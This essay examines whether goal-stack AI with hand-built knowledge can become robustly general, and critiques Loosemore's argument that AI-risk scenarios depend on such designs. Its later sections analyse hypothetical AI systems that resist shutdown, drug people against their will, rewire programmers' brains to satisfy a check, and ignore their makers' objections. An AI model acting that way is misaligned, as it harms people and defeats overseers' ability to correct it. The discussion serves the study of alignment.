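# Whether AI Built Around Explicit Goals Can Become Robustly General, and Whether Arguments for AI Risk Depend on It

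## Goal stacks, utility functions and hand-built knowledge

From the 1950s to the 1980s, much AI research went into programs that reason with symbols. Such a program stores its goal as a written statement, splits it into subgoals, and works out how to reach them using facts and rules that people have typed in. Often the subgoals sit in a *goal stack*, an ordered list in which the program works on the top item and removes it once it is achieved. Today's chatbots are instead built by training a neural network on enormous amounts of text, and most of their knowledge comes from that training rather than from facts and rules entered by hand.

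The older designs still come up in arguments about AI risk because several famous catastrophe scenarios feature a machine that pursues a written-in goal to absurd lengths. Critics of those scenarios make two claims. The *capability claim* is that goal-stack designs with hand-built knowledge (facts and rules that people write into a system, rather than ones it learns from data) may never become robustly general (roughly, reliably competent across many kinds of task). The *dependence claim* is that conclusions about AI threats hold only if such designs work. The AI researcher Loosemore argues for both in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014).

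The capability claim and the dependence claim could each be true without the other. Suppose goal stacks are a dead end, but a trained network becomes very capable and keeps steering towards some harmful outcome whatever gets in its way. Then the capability claim is true and the dependence claim is false. The essay *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* is about this sort of machine. It predicts that AI will need "robust goal-directed behavior" to run scientific projects lasting several years, and it bases this on the difficulty of the task, without assuming a goal stack. Now suppose instead that somebody builds a robustly general goal-stack machine by hand, and only machines of that sort turn out to be dangerous. Then the dependence claim is true, the capability claim is false, and the scenarios deserve a good deal of worry.

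So a critic who wants to dismiss the threats needs to claim both that goal-stack designs *may* never work and that the threats need such designs. Even then, it follows only that the threats *may* never arise.

### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. It grew out of an earlier program that proved theorems in logic, and its central technique was *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current situation with the goal and picks out a difference between them. It then looks up an operator (a permitted move) that tends to reduce that kind of difference and tries to apply it. If the operator doesn't fit the current situation, the program sets a subgoal of reaching a situation where it does, and repeats the procedure on that subgoal.

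Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes three types of goal that call on one another: transform one object into another, reduce a difference, and apply an operator. One problem in the guide is to turn the formula "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two formulas differ in the order of their parts, and the first has an "if" where the second has an "or". An operator that swaps the two sides of the "and" removes the first difference. Rewriting "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q" removes the second, and swapping the two sides of the "or" then puts Q before P.

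GPS already has most of a goal stack. It attempts one goal at a time and, depending on how the attempt goes, moves down to a newly created subgoal or back up to the goal above.

Newell and Simon thought this line of work could lead to general intelligence. In their Turing Award lecture, they argued that a physical system for manipulating symbols has everything that general intelligence requires (Newell and Simon, 1976). This view is nearly the opposite of the capability claim, but the two don't strictly contradict each other, because the capability claim concerns systems whose knowledge people write, and a symbol system could in principle learn its symbols and rules.

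### Goal-stack planning in STRIPS

The classic planner in this tradition is STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, designed for a robot that moves between rooms and pushes boxes. It needs a *world model*, the part of a system that predicts what will follow from an action. In STRIPS this is a collection of logical sentences ("box B is at location b") together with a description of each action the robot can take. A description has three parts:

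- the preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible;
- the delete list, which names the facts that may stop being true;
- the add list, which names the facts that become true.

In STRIPS, the preconditions for pushing an object from m to n are that the robot and the object are both at m. The delete list removes those two facts, and the add list puts the robot and the object at n. The lists leave out the other boxes in the room by design, because STRIPS assumes that anything they don't mention stays as it was. *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), compares this with a system by Cordell Green that needed special rules saying that a box stays put when the robot drives somewhere else. Green's system might have to prove this again after every move.

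*Planning 1*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives three rules for the stack. If the top item is a goal that does not hold in the current state, the planner finds an action that would achieve it and pushes that action and its preconditions onto the stack. If the top item is a goal that already holds, the planner pops it off the stack. If the top item is an action, the planner adds it to the plan and updates the state using the action's add and delete lists. These steps all take place in the world model, and the robot moves only when another part of the system executes the plan.

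The original program did slightly more than these rules suggest. Several actions may serve the same goal, so STRIPS kept a tree of alternatives, each pairing a world model with its own goal list, and used a rule of thumb to choose which to work on next. In their 1970 note, written before the program was finished, Nilsson and Fikes also planned to let it leave details open. In the note's worked example, the robot stands at a, box B is at b and box C is at c, and the goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The planner starts with C. Pushing C requires the robot to be at c, so the first action is to go to c. The second is to push C, with the destination left open. The planner then turns to B and finds that pushing B requires the robot to be at b, so it chooses b as the destination for C, which leaves the robot where it needs to be. The third action is to push B to k. The version that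 Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971 settled every such detail before applying an action, and they left the looser method for further study.

Fikes and Nilsson, looking back, recalled that planning research concentrated for many years on problems in this simple form.

### A blocks-world case

The blocks world is a toy setting with a table, some blocks and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it.

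Suppose C sits on A, and B is on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A goal-stack planner splits this into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", and places a check beneath them on the stack that both hold at once. Cardiff University's *Blocks World*, another set of teaching notes, works through the case where the planner takes "A on B" first. The table below shows the stack at each step. Each action replaces the goal it will achieve, and the table includes only the preconditions that the planner has to act on.

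| Step | Stack, top item first | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on B; B on C; check both | A is not on B. Stacking it there requires holding A. |
| 2 | hold A; stack A on B; B on C; check both | Picking up A requires A to be clear and the hand to be empty. |
| 3 | A clear; hand empty; pick up A; stack A on B; B on C; check both | C sits on A, so C has to come off. |
| 4 | unstack C from A; hand empty; pick up A; stack A on B; B on C; check both | Action 1: unstack C from A. |
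| 5 | hand empty; pick up A; stack A on B; B on C; check both | The hand now holds C. Action 2: put C down. |
| 6 | pick up A; stack A on B; B on C; check both | Actions 3 and 4: pick up A, stack it on B. |
| 7 | B on C; check both | Moving B requires B to be clear, and A now sits on it. |
| 8 | unstack A from B; hand empty; pick up B; stack B on C; check both | Actions 5 to 8: unstack A, put A down, pick up B, stack B on C. |
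| 9 | check both | B is on C, but A is no longer on B. That subgoal goes back on the stack. |
| 10 | pick up A; stack A on B; check both | Actions 9 and 10: pick up A, stack it on B. |
| 11 | check both | Both hold, and the stack empties. |

That makes ten actions where six would do. Action 5 undoes action 4, and action 6 undoes action 3. Without those four, the plan is to unstack C, put it down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

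Starting with "B on C" does not help, because the planner puts B on C while C still sits on A, and then has to dismantle the pile to reach A. This route takes fourteen actions under the same rules.

The problem arises because the planner treats the two subgoals as independent when they aren't. It is called the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman, whose *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973) presented HACKER, a program that wrote problem-solving procedures and stored them in a library for reuse. Teachers of the subject disagree a little about how serious the anomaly is. According to UMBC, classic STRIPS couldn't handle it, though with minor modifications it could solve simple cases. The planner in the table reaches the goal inefficiently, and only because of the final check at the bottom of the stack. UMBC also gives a milder case in which all three blocks start on the table.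 The plan takes four actions if "B on C" is written first and eight if "A on B" is.

Later planners handle the anomaly by interleaving steps that serve different subgoals. As Dyer notes in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, the first and last steps of the good plan serve "A on B", while the middle ones serve "B on C". A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the next cannot produce that order.

Cardiff University shows how a planner called TWEAK finds the six-action plan. TWEAK begins with the two stacking actions the goal obviously needs and leaves their order open. It adds steps to meet their preconditions, then looks for steps that would undo another step's preconditions. Stacking A on B would leave B covered, and picking up B requires B to be clear, so picking up B must come earlier. A handful of constraints like this one produces the plan. University of Minnesota Duluth teaching slides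 describe the standard method for this kind of planning as sound and complete, meaning that its plans are correct and it will find one if one exists.

The anomaly is therefore weak evidence for the capability claim. It exposed a bad way of ordering subgoals, and researchers fixed it without giving up explicit goals, since TWEAK's goal is as explicit as the one in STRIPS. But a person still has to write down what each action, such as "stack", requires and changes, and has to do this again for every new setting.

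The classic planners also relied on strong simplifying assumptions. UMBC lists the usual ones: actions have certain effects, nothing changes unless the planner's own agent changes it, and the agent knows the complete state of the world. Real planning systems can relax many of these, but without certainty they need a way to determine how much risk of failure is acceptable in a plan, and a goal stack doesn't provide one.

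### The expected-utility rule

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. When the system can't be sure what an action will lead to, it weights each number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The rule is to take the action with the highest EU. The probabilities come from the world model, and the utilities encode the system's purpose.

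Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route with stairs or a long route without them. A parcel that arrives on time is worth 10, a late one 6 and a broken one 0. On the short route the robot has an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of breaking the parcel. On the long route it has a 95% chance of arriving late and a 5% chance of breaking the parcel.

- Short route: 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 = 8.0
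- Long route: 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.7

The robot takes the stairs. If only one number changes, so that a broken parcel counts as −20, the short route drops to 8.0 − 4.0 = 4.0 and the long one to 5.7 − 1.0 = 4.7, so the robot takes the long route.

A goal stack holding "parcel delivered" can't express any of this. Late and on time both count as delivered, and a classic planner would accept the first route its search found. The planner also stops once it has popped the last goal, whereas a utility maximiser has no equivalent of popping. If its utility is 1 for "delivered" and 0 for everything else, which looks just like a goal, it will still choose a plan with a 99% chance of success over one with 98%, however much worse the first plan is for things the function leaves out.

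A machine can use both mechanisms, with a goal stack to build plans and a utility function to choose between them. Loosemore has such a combination in mind. But a machine can also have one without the other. STRIPS had a goal stack but no utilities, and a program that uses the formula above to choose between two delivery routes needs no stack.

A utility function can be an actual component of a machine, such as a table of numbers that a robot consults, or it can be only an observer's summary of behavior. For example, water running downhill behaves as if it preferred lower places, so an observer can describe it with a utility function that assigns more utility to lower places, even though the water contains no such function. The claim that every AI "has a utility function" could use the term in either sense, but an engineer can learn how the machine works inside only if the function is a component.

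### Four properties that people run together

"Goal-stack AI" tends to call up a whole package. The package has at least four parts, and real systems mix them freely.

An *explicit goal* is stored in an identifiable part of the system, which the system consults when it chooses actions. A *fixed goal* is one that the system cannot change by learning or thinking. A thermostat's goal is explicit because it is stored in the dial's setting, and fixed because people can change that setting but the thermostat's temperature readings cannot. *Explicit search over plans* means that the system generates possible courses of action and compares them before acting, which a thermostat does not do. The last part is *hand-built knowledge*.

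| System | Explicit goal | Fixed goal | Search over plans | Hand-built knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | Yes | Yes, during a run | Yes | Yes |
| Cyc, a vast hand-written store of common-sense facts | Only the question somebody puts to it | Yes, while answering | Mainly for proofs | Yes |
| Self-taught game player | Yes: win the game | Yes | Yes | The rules at most |
| Chatbot | None built in, but a prompt can state one | No | No separate part for it | Very little |
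| Chatbot-based agent | Yes, as text: a task, often a to-do list | No | Sometimes | Instructions and tool descriptions |
| Human | None that anyone can point to | No | Sometimes | No |

Some of these entries are arguable, especially the chatbot's. Its training objective, such as predicting the next word or earning high ratings, is not an explicit goal in the sense used here, though one might call it the chatbot's goal. The training process uses the objective to adjust the network, but the finished chatbot doesn't look it up when it answers a question. A request in the prompt comes closer to an explicit goal, because it has a definite location and shapes what the chatbot does next. A chatbot-based agent, which works through a task in many steps with tools, may even keep a written list of subgoals that looks a lot like a goal stack. However, the agent can reinterpret or rewrite that list as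 it goes, which GPS could never do with the problem it was working on.

Only the General Problem Solver (GPS) has all four properties outright. The self-taught game player is the most instructive row because it has an explicit, fixed goal and uses search, but has almost no hand-built knowledge. If hand-written facts held the old systems back, that counts against GPS and Cyc but not against the game player, so it would not by itself show that explicit goals fail. The human row bears on the other claim, because people pursue outcomes stubbornly and sometimes dangerously, yet no one has found a separate component in them that stores a goal.

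### What robust generality means

*Robust generality* is reliable competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, without new engineering for each.

Despite its name, GPS fails the last part, because its method was general but a person had to extend its competence one subject at a time. Its core contained no knowledge of any particular subject. To work on a problem, it needed what Newell calls a task environment, the collection of particulars that amounts to "knowing about chess" or knowing about logic. The version he documents had two complete task environments, one for symbolic logic and one for missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, and the logic environment took up another 2,100, nearly half as much. To add a third subject, someone had to write its operators, a ranking of the differences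 between objects, a table showing which operators reduce which differences, and routines for comparing objects.

High scores on a fixed set of tasks don't show that a system is robustly general either. Engineers who know the tasks in advance can build or train for them, and the score is then weak evidence of how the system would do on unfamiliar tasks. A system can also score well but be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four. Given several attempts, the models could solve nearly all of them, but they were often inconsistent when a question was repeated or its surface details were slightly changed. The weakness was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra thinking time helped little.

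People also get easy questions wrong, so reliability must allow for some errors, and robust generality must be a matter of degree. GPS worked dependably on its two subjects but couldn't handle a third until a programmer added it. A 2026 chatbot can attempt almost any subject without new engineering, but it may not answer the same easy question correctly twice.

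## Loosemore's argument against goal-stack AI and the scenarios built on it

In 2014 Loosemore presented a paper at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticising three stories about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. The stories' names are his own. The Gobbling Psychopath grabs resources and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects such drives in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". The Maverick Nanny has orders to make people happy and puts everybody on a dopamine drip. The Smiley Tiling Berserker has learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

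Loosemore reasons from four premises:

1. People find these stories credible because they assume that every future AGI will be a "Canonical Logical AI", a machine that reasons with logical statements and keeps its goals in the same form.
2. The stories also need this machine to treat its own conclusions as beyond question.
3. A machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its conclusions are sometimes wrong.
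4. No intelligent machine could tolerate the contradiction between knowing this and acting as if it were infallible.

He concludes that the machine in the stories could not last. It would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as something safer.

### Canonical Logical AI

Four features define the class. The machine has "atoms" of knowledge that represent things in the world, logical machinery for joining atoms into statements, a degree of truth for every statement, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones that preserve truth.

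Loosemore adds two conditions that keep anything like a neural network out of the core. Atoms can't contain active machinery that makes combinations of them behave unpredictably. Each atom must also have a clear meaning of its own, so a cluster of individually meaningless atoms can't represent a thing in the world. A neural network could still handle vision outside the core.

The last component is a motivation and goal management system. It holds goal statements in the same notation as the machine's knowledge, splits them into subgoals, and uses an expected utility function to score states of the world. Loosemore presents it as a descendant of means-ends analysis. STRIPS nearly fits the definition, mainly lacking the utility function.

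A machine could learn all its knowledge, rather than have people write it, and still meet this definition, provided each symbol meant something definite. Loosemore's objection to hand-built knowledge comes from an older complaint, which he made in 2005 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He said the logical approach starts with assumptions about a system's basic mechanisms, then stretches the design until the system can acquire its own knowledge. In his view, this leaves the hardest part, learning and connecting symbols to what the senses detect, until last. Wilson (2005) called this a straw man in *Re*, a reply on the same list. According to Wilson, nobody there worked that way except possibly the team behind Cyc, and better logic-based approaches avoided the problem.

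Loosemore also drew on the study of complex systems, whose overall behavior nobody can calculate from the rules that their parts follow. If intelligence is such a system, designers can't pick the right parts by looking at how human reasoning seems to work. They have to build many variants and see how each one behaves.

Loosemore's most specific objection to goal stacks came in another mailing-list exchange, about Omohundro's drives. A goal such as "put the red pyramid on top of the green block" works in a stack because the planner can test whether it has been met. "Improve yourself" has no such test, and a machine could interpret it in countless ways. His correspondent replied that the problem was the vague goal, and that a goal with proper evaluation criteria would work. That is fair, but nobody knows how to write down such criteria for many of the things people want from a general assistant.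 The objection is a decent argument for the capability claim, but it gives no reassurance about safety, because a powerful machine that might interpret its goal in countless ways is not safe.

### Swarm Relaxation

Loosemore's alternative is *Swarm Relaxation*. Its atoms need not mean anything individually. Each atom keeps adjusting its state to fit the others, under many weak constraints. The system can violate a weak constraint when enough other constraints conflict with it.

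Reading bad handwriting works a bit like this. A reader sees the same ambiguous scrawl as an H between T and E and as an A between C and T. The shape of the mark, the neighbouring letters and the familiar words all influence the reader, who settles on the letter that fits most of them.

A textbook network of this kind has units that are on (1) or off (0). A weight w is positive if two units support each other and negative if they conflict. The network's overall agreement is

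A = Σ w(i, j) × s(i) × s(j), summed over all pairs of units

where s(i) is the state of unit i. One at a time, each unit switches on if the weights from its active neighbours add up to more than zero, and off if they add up to less. Every switch raises A, so the network settles into a state that no single switch can improve.

Loosemore expects motivation to work the same way. A plan to drug unwilling people would conflict with many things the system knows about happiness and consent. Together, these conflicts would lead the system to reject the plan, even though no single one would be enough.

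The correspondent from the exchange about drives objected that the weighted sum of such a system's urges and constraints is itself a utility function. In the textbook network, A is that sum. But A is an observer's summary, as in the example of water running downhill, and it measures the network's internal states rather than outcomes in the world. A's existence is no reason to expect the network to pursue anything relentlessly.

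How much safety the constraints provide depends on whether they fail together. In a later online discussion, Loosemore said that a terrible plan could get through only if most of the relevant constraints, probably thousands, failed at once and independently. Even with only nine constraints, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that five or more are wrong is about 0.09% if the errors are independent. If all nine come from the same faulty source and go wrong together, the chance is 10%, and adding another thousand from that source doesn't reduce it. A system that learns its constraints from one body of text, or from one group of trainers, may be closer to the second case. His critic in that discussion added that a picture usually has a correct interpretation, while people disagree about what counts as friendly behavior.

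In a longer version of the essay, from July 2014, Loosemore predicts that Swarm Relaxation systems will be "inherently stable". This prediction is also in tension with his own view of complexity. If nobody can calculate how an intelligent system will behave from its parts, that should apply to Swarm Relaxation too.

### Zero against seven billion

Loosemore counts about seven billion Swarm Relaxation intelligences working at or near the human level, all of them people, and no Canonical Logical AIs.

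In the symposium paper, Loosemore reasonably argues that zero examples is a poor basis for claims about how such machines will "inevitably" behave. By July he had gone further, writing that the logical design "just does not work" and will always produce systems less intelligent than humans.

The count of seven billion human minds doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that whatever the brain does can work, but the claim that the brain uses weak constraint relaxation is a theory, which Loosemore takes from neural network research in the 1980s. Even if the theory is right, one working design doesn't show that the others fail. Loosemore compares AI in 2014 to the stage of aviation when inventors tinkered with flapping wings. In 1900 every creature that could fly flapped, and no powered aeroplane had yet carried a person, so the same kind of count would have favoured flapping wings.

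No one had built a general AI using either goal stacks or Swarm Relaxation. Loosemore admits this about Swarm Relaxation, and says there was little or no research into using the idea for a whole AGI.

Decades of failed attempts are still evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely success was by then if the approach could work at all. Take someone who starts out thinking that logical designs have a 50% chance of being workable. If a workable design would have had a 60% chance of producing a general system by 2014, then seeing none should lower that 50% to

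(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

If the chance of success by 2014 was 10%, perhaps because computers were too slow, the figure falls only to about 47%. The fact that no such system exists proves that none will work only if a workable one would certainly have been built already.

The general-purpose systems that arrived later were trained networks, which store information across a huge number of learned weights. This counts somewhat in Loosemore's favor. But a chatbot passes its input through a fixed series of layers for each word it produces and does not settle into an answer as the textbook network does, so its success only loosely supports Swarm Relaxation.

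### What AI builders thought of goal stacks

About a year after the symposium, Loosemore defended the paper online by appealing to professional opinion. He wrote that a large community of real AI builders considers a utility-function-based goal stack so unworkable that nobody will ever use it in a real AI. He said that every builder who came to the symposium agreed, and that he had rejected the approach himself in the mid-1980s. He knew of only four other people working on real AGI designs, and he was sure that three of them, including Ben Goertzel, completely accepted the logic of his paper.

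Goertzel's own publications don't fit this well. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) describe their plans for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. They advise designers to give an AGI one or more explicit, relatively stable "top goals", let it derive subgoals from them, and have the explicit pursuit of these goals govern a significant share of what it does. They also want goals to be more rigorous and precise than human ones, arguing that people are often not consistently ethical and that a human-like motivation system might behave badly with superhuman power.

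OpenCog is not a Canonical Logical AI, because it mixes logical statements with parts that work more like a neural network, and its designers leave room for spontaneous activity that serves no explicit goal. They suggest embedding each top goal in a network of related concepts and giving the AI the goal of understanding its other goals better. They also warn that a machine with explicit goals won't necessarily pursue them, because its other processes may interfere.

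Goertzel might well accept Loosemore's reasoning about the nanny and still want explicit goals. But the suggestion that serious builders had abandoned such goals is wrong. Goertzel's conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also suggests they had not. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel calls it "very useful" to separate a system's goal strictly from its methods, and says the idea guides his practical work, although he sees limits to it. His example of a possible goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. On this view, a machine that did so would count as intelligent. Loosemore thinks a definition of intelligence with that result is a sleight of hand.

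AGI researchers agreed more about hand-written knowledge. Goertzel and Pitt report that most of them doubt that a fully explicit system like Cyc can reach advanced AGI with feasible computing resources. Researchers' opinion around 2012 therefore gave the capability claim some support when applied to hand-written knowledge, but much less when applied to explicit goals.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

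The second half of Loosemore's argument would matter even if somebody built a working logical AGI. The simplest logic programs accept a new statement only if they can prove it from statements they already accept. Better ones can retract statements and handle probabilities. Loosemore thinks the machines in doomsday stories still share one trait with the simplest programs. Such a machine may conclude that something is only 90% likely, but it can't then consider that the reasoning behind that conclusion might be wrong. He calls this the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*.

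An intelligent machine would have many reasons to doubt itself. It would know that abstract terms have imprecise boundaries, that new information can overturn old beliefs, and that its probabilities may be inaccurate. It would also know that updates to its reasoning engine can have unexpected effects, and that it sometimes has to stop a search early, so its answer may depend on where it stopped.

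Loosemore's test case is the nanny. Her programmers tell her that her reasoning engine makes mistakes, and that the dopamine plan is a perfect example because it is a design error that defeats their intentions. Loosemore says the story makes sense only if she replies "I don't care." He finds the same attitude in a paper by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who compare a superintelligence to a genie that recognises only precise specifications and ignores common sense.

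In the July version, Loosemore also argues that if the nanny ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip, it probably made similar blunders throughout its development, in which case it could never have become superintelligent.

That is a good argument against a machine that won't correct its factual mistakes. If it overestimates the strength of its bridges, they will collapse, and it will stay incompetent unless it learns from this. But if a machine pursues pleasure when its makers wanted well-being, its plans may work perfectly. Only its makers' objections would reveal the difference, and they might not object until the machine could do something drastic.

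The last step, in which the machine repairs itself, is incoherent. If the doctrine governs the machine, evidence of the machine's own errors can't influence it, so it has no reason to change its design. If such evidence can influence the machine, the doctrine doesn't govern it, and it has no contradiction to remove.

### The smiley-face dispute

An older dispute illustrates the disagreement. In 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines around human happiness, an idea he later gave up. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI imagined a superintelligence that measured its success with a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. He argued that the machine would seem fine during development, but that once it could build things molecule by molecule, it might discover that the network also classified tiny smiley faces as smiling.

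Hibbard replied that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Loosemore thinks the reply is quite reasonable. Yudkowsky answered that even a million training pictures don't determine how the network will classify something unlike all of them. If the network did exclude tiny smileys, the machine would produce as many real smiling faces as the available matter allowed.

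Hibbard's contradiction disappears if the two abilities belong to different parts of the machine. Its world model can easily distinguish a smiley from a person, but the network that scores its success, and so determines what the machine pursues, can't.

Loosemore's remedy is to add checking code, a separate part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea but warned that it could go wrong. His example was a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code, which might do best by rewiring their brains. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, another version of Loosemore's essay, calls this a bait-and-switch, because a machine that has to ask before it acts would also have to ask before rewiring the programmers. Loosemore thinks Yudkowsky has assumed,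 without saying so, that efficiency overrides everything else, when a designer could easily rank it lower.

The answer depends on how the programmers write the check. Suppose the machine must maximise a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. Correcting the code would raise the programmers' score to 0.95, and rewiring the programmers would raise it to 1. The machine picks rewiring because it gives the higher score. Efficiency plays no part in this choice, and the machine doesn't override the check, which only requires maximising the score. Suppose instead that no plan may begin until the programmers, as they are now, have approved it. Then the machine can't start rewiring them without that approval, and Loosemore is right about this design. He has shown that a better check exists, but the programmers would still need to specify what counts as a plan and as approval, including whether the machine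 may persuade them to approve.

### A certain goal and uncertain reasoning

Loosemore's second premise has a more basic problem. The scenario requires only that the nanny's reasoning can't revise her goal, so she doesn't have to be certain of that reasoning.

The expected-utility rule shows this because it keeps beliefs and goals in separate terms. Suppose the nanny scores outcomes by the amount of pleasure in human brains. A drip that works scores 100, a drip that fails scores 0, and a pleasant ordinary world is certain to score 60. She gives the drip a 70% chance of working, so its expected score is 70 and she prefers it. Her programmers then remind her that her reasoning engine makes mistakes, and she lowers the chance to 50%. The drip's expected score falls to 50, so she now prefers the ordinary world.

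So a nanny who doubts herself can behave better, at least until further tests restore her confidence. But Loosemore's imagined conversation treats a mistaken goal as if it were a mistaken inference. If the programmers say only that the drip isn't what they meant, she can believe them completely and still choose it, because it still has a 70% chance of producing pleasure and her formula has no term for what they meant. When she says "I don't care", she is accurately describing how she chooses, without claiming to be infallible.

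People behave rather like this towards evolution. They know that sexual desire exists because it led to offspring, but they use contraception anyway, without feeling they have made a logical error.

Loosemore's critics concluded that an AI can understand what its makers meant, perhaps even understand human values better than any human does, without pursuing it. That understanding changes what the AI pursues only if something in its design makes it do so. Telling the AI to adopt its makers' true intentions once it is clever enough to grasp them doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to turn that instruction into code before the AI is that clever, and any flaw in the code goes on shaping what the AI later becomes.

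Loosemore had met this objection in 2005, when Brian Atkins asked on the SL4 list where, in the software of an AI whose only goal is paperclips, the decision to override that goal would come from. Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, answered that self-understanding can override a built-in motive. His example was that he sometimes shouted at his son under stress and would permanently switch off his anger if he could. He said this wish came from "pure self-knowledge", but it seems much more likely that it came from love for his son, which is another motive. A machine with only one motive has no other motive that could lead it to override the first.

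The same message imagines an AI with no motive except curiosity, which realises that it could choose to enjoy anything. Loosemore thinks it would probably choose compassion, because some other motives risk destroying all sentient life, including the AI itself. But he concedes that this isn't a law of nature and that the AI would have "no criteria either way", so his case for a kind choice rests only on a slight inclination.

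### Walling the goal off from knowledge

An AI can keep a fixed goal while its world model learns everything else. One participant in the discussions of Loosemore's essay compared this to an AI with a faulty built-in arithmetic routine. The AI might learn a lot of mathematics, but whenever it checked a sum, it would run the same routine and confirm the wrong answer.

Loosemore's defenders reasonably replied that if an AI learns what "happiness" means from millions of conversations, engineers would have no reason to give it a second, cruder definition and forbid it to compare the two. They could do that, just as they could build a car whose wheels fall off at the press of a button, but it would take extra work and nobody would want the result. Loosemore also pointed out that the scenarios are supposed to describe what happens after the designers have done their best.

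This rejoinder works well when the machine stores its goal in its ordinary vocabulary, as Loosemore's definition of a Canonical Logical AI requires. If the goal contains the term "happiness" and the machine knows that its grasp of the term is imperfect, its programmers' protests are evidence about what the goal means. The rejoinder doesn't help when the goal is a measurement, such as the output of the smiling-face network or the level of a chemical in the brain, because the protests give the machine no new information about what that measurement will be.

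Engineers have since connected goals to learned knowledge. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developers then train it on the results. The model's own understanding of the principles helps shape its behavior, and this doesn't require a separate mind inside the machine.

But there are ordinary reasons to limit how much a system's learning can change its goal. A learning process needs a standard for improvement, and engineers often supply one as a score. A goal that follows the machine's beliefs also changes whenever someone manipulates those beliefs or the machine's own faulty reasoning distorts them. Goertzel and Pitt wanted top goals to be stable for safety, but they were unsure how immutable to make them.

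A goal connected to the machine's knowledge must also be connected to the right concept. "What makes people happy" and "what makes people report that they are happy" may match in nearly every example the machine encounters. The machine could understand the difference perfectly and still have the second as its goal.

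## Why hand-built knowledge has not produced general intelligence

Loosemore's count of zero logical AGIs does not explain why the approach failed. Researchers who tried to write down what a general intelligence needs to know ran into several difficulties, which critics tend to lump together. Logicians have mostly solved the most famous one, but a more mundane one, the amount that people have to write, remains.

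### The frame problem

The *frame problem* is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* introduces it with a program that has two rules. Painting an object gives it the new color, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose someone paints a red block blue in the house and then carries it to the garden. The program can prove that the block is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a block changes its color.

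The obvious fix is to add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, that takes almost M × N rules. A household robot that can perform 100 actions and tracks 500 properties would need nearly 50,000 rules, most of them as trivial as "opening a window doesn't change the color of the carpet".

STRIPS assumes that everything else stays the same. Expressing this assumption in logic was harder. In classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, but "things stay as they are" has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as moving a block into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore devised logics in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. Early versions had trouble with a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. They didn't settle whether the victim died or the gun unloaded itself during the wait, because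 both outcomes involve the same number of changes. Later logics handle such cases, and the encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

There is still the broader problem of working out which facts are relevant. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, the cup's location changes but the room's temperature doesn't. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with millions of stored facts can't recheck them all whenever it moves its arm, so most programs update only the facts that the action obviously affects, and they would miss the spoon. Which facts matter also depends on the robot's task, since being able to fill the cup matters for making tea, and having a clear shelf matters for cleaning the cupboard.

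A robot needs some way to decide what to consider. That method doesn't have to be perfect, since people overlook things like spoons too, but nobody has managed to write general rules for it.

### The qualification problem

The *qualification problem* is the difficulty of listing everything that could stop an action from working. John McCarthy's *Circumscription* illustrates it with missionaries and cannibals, the river-crossing puzzle that GPS also worked on. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to an uncooperative listener, who objects that the rowboat might leak or have no oars. Once he rules these out, the listener suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat. A rule that tried to cover every such possibility would be almost impossible to apply, and someone could always think of one it missed.

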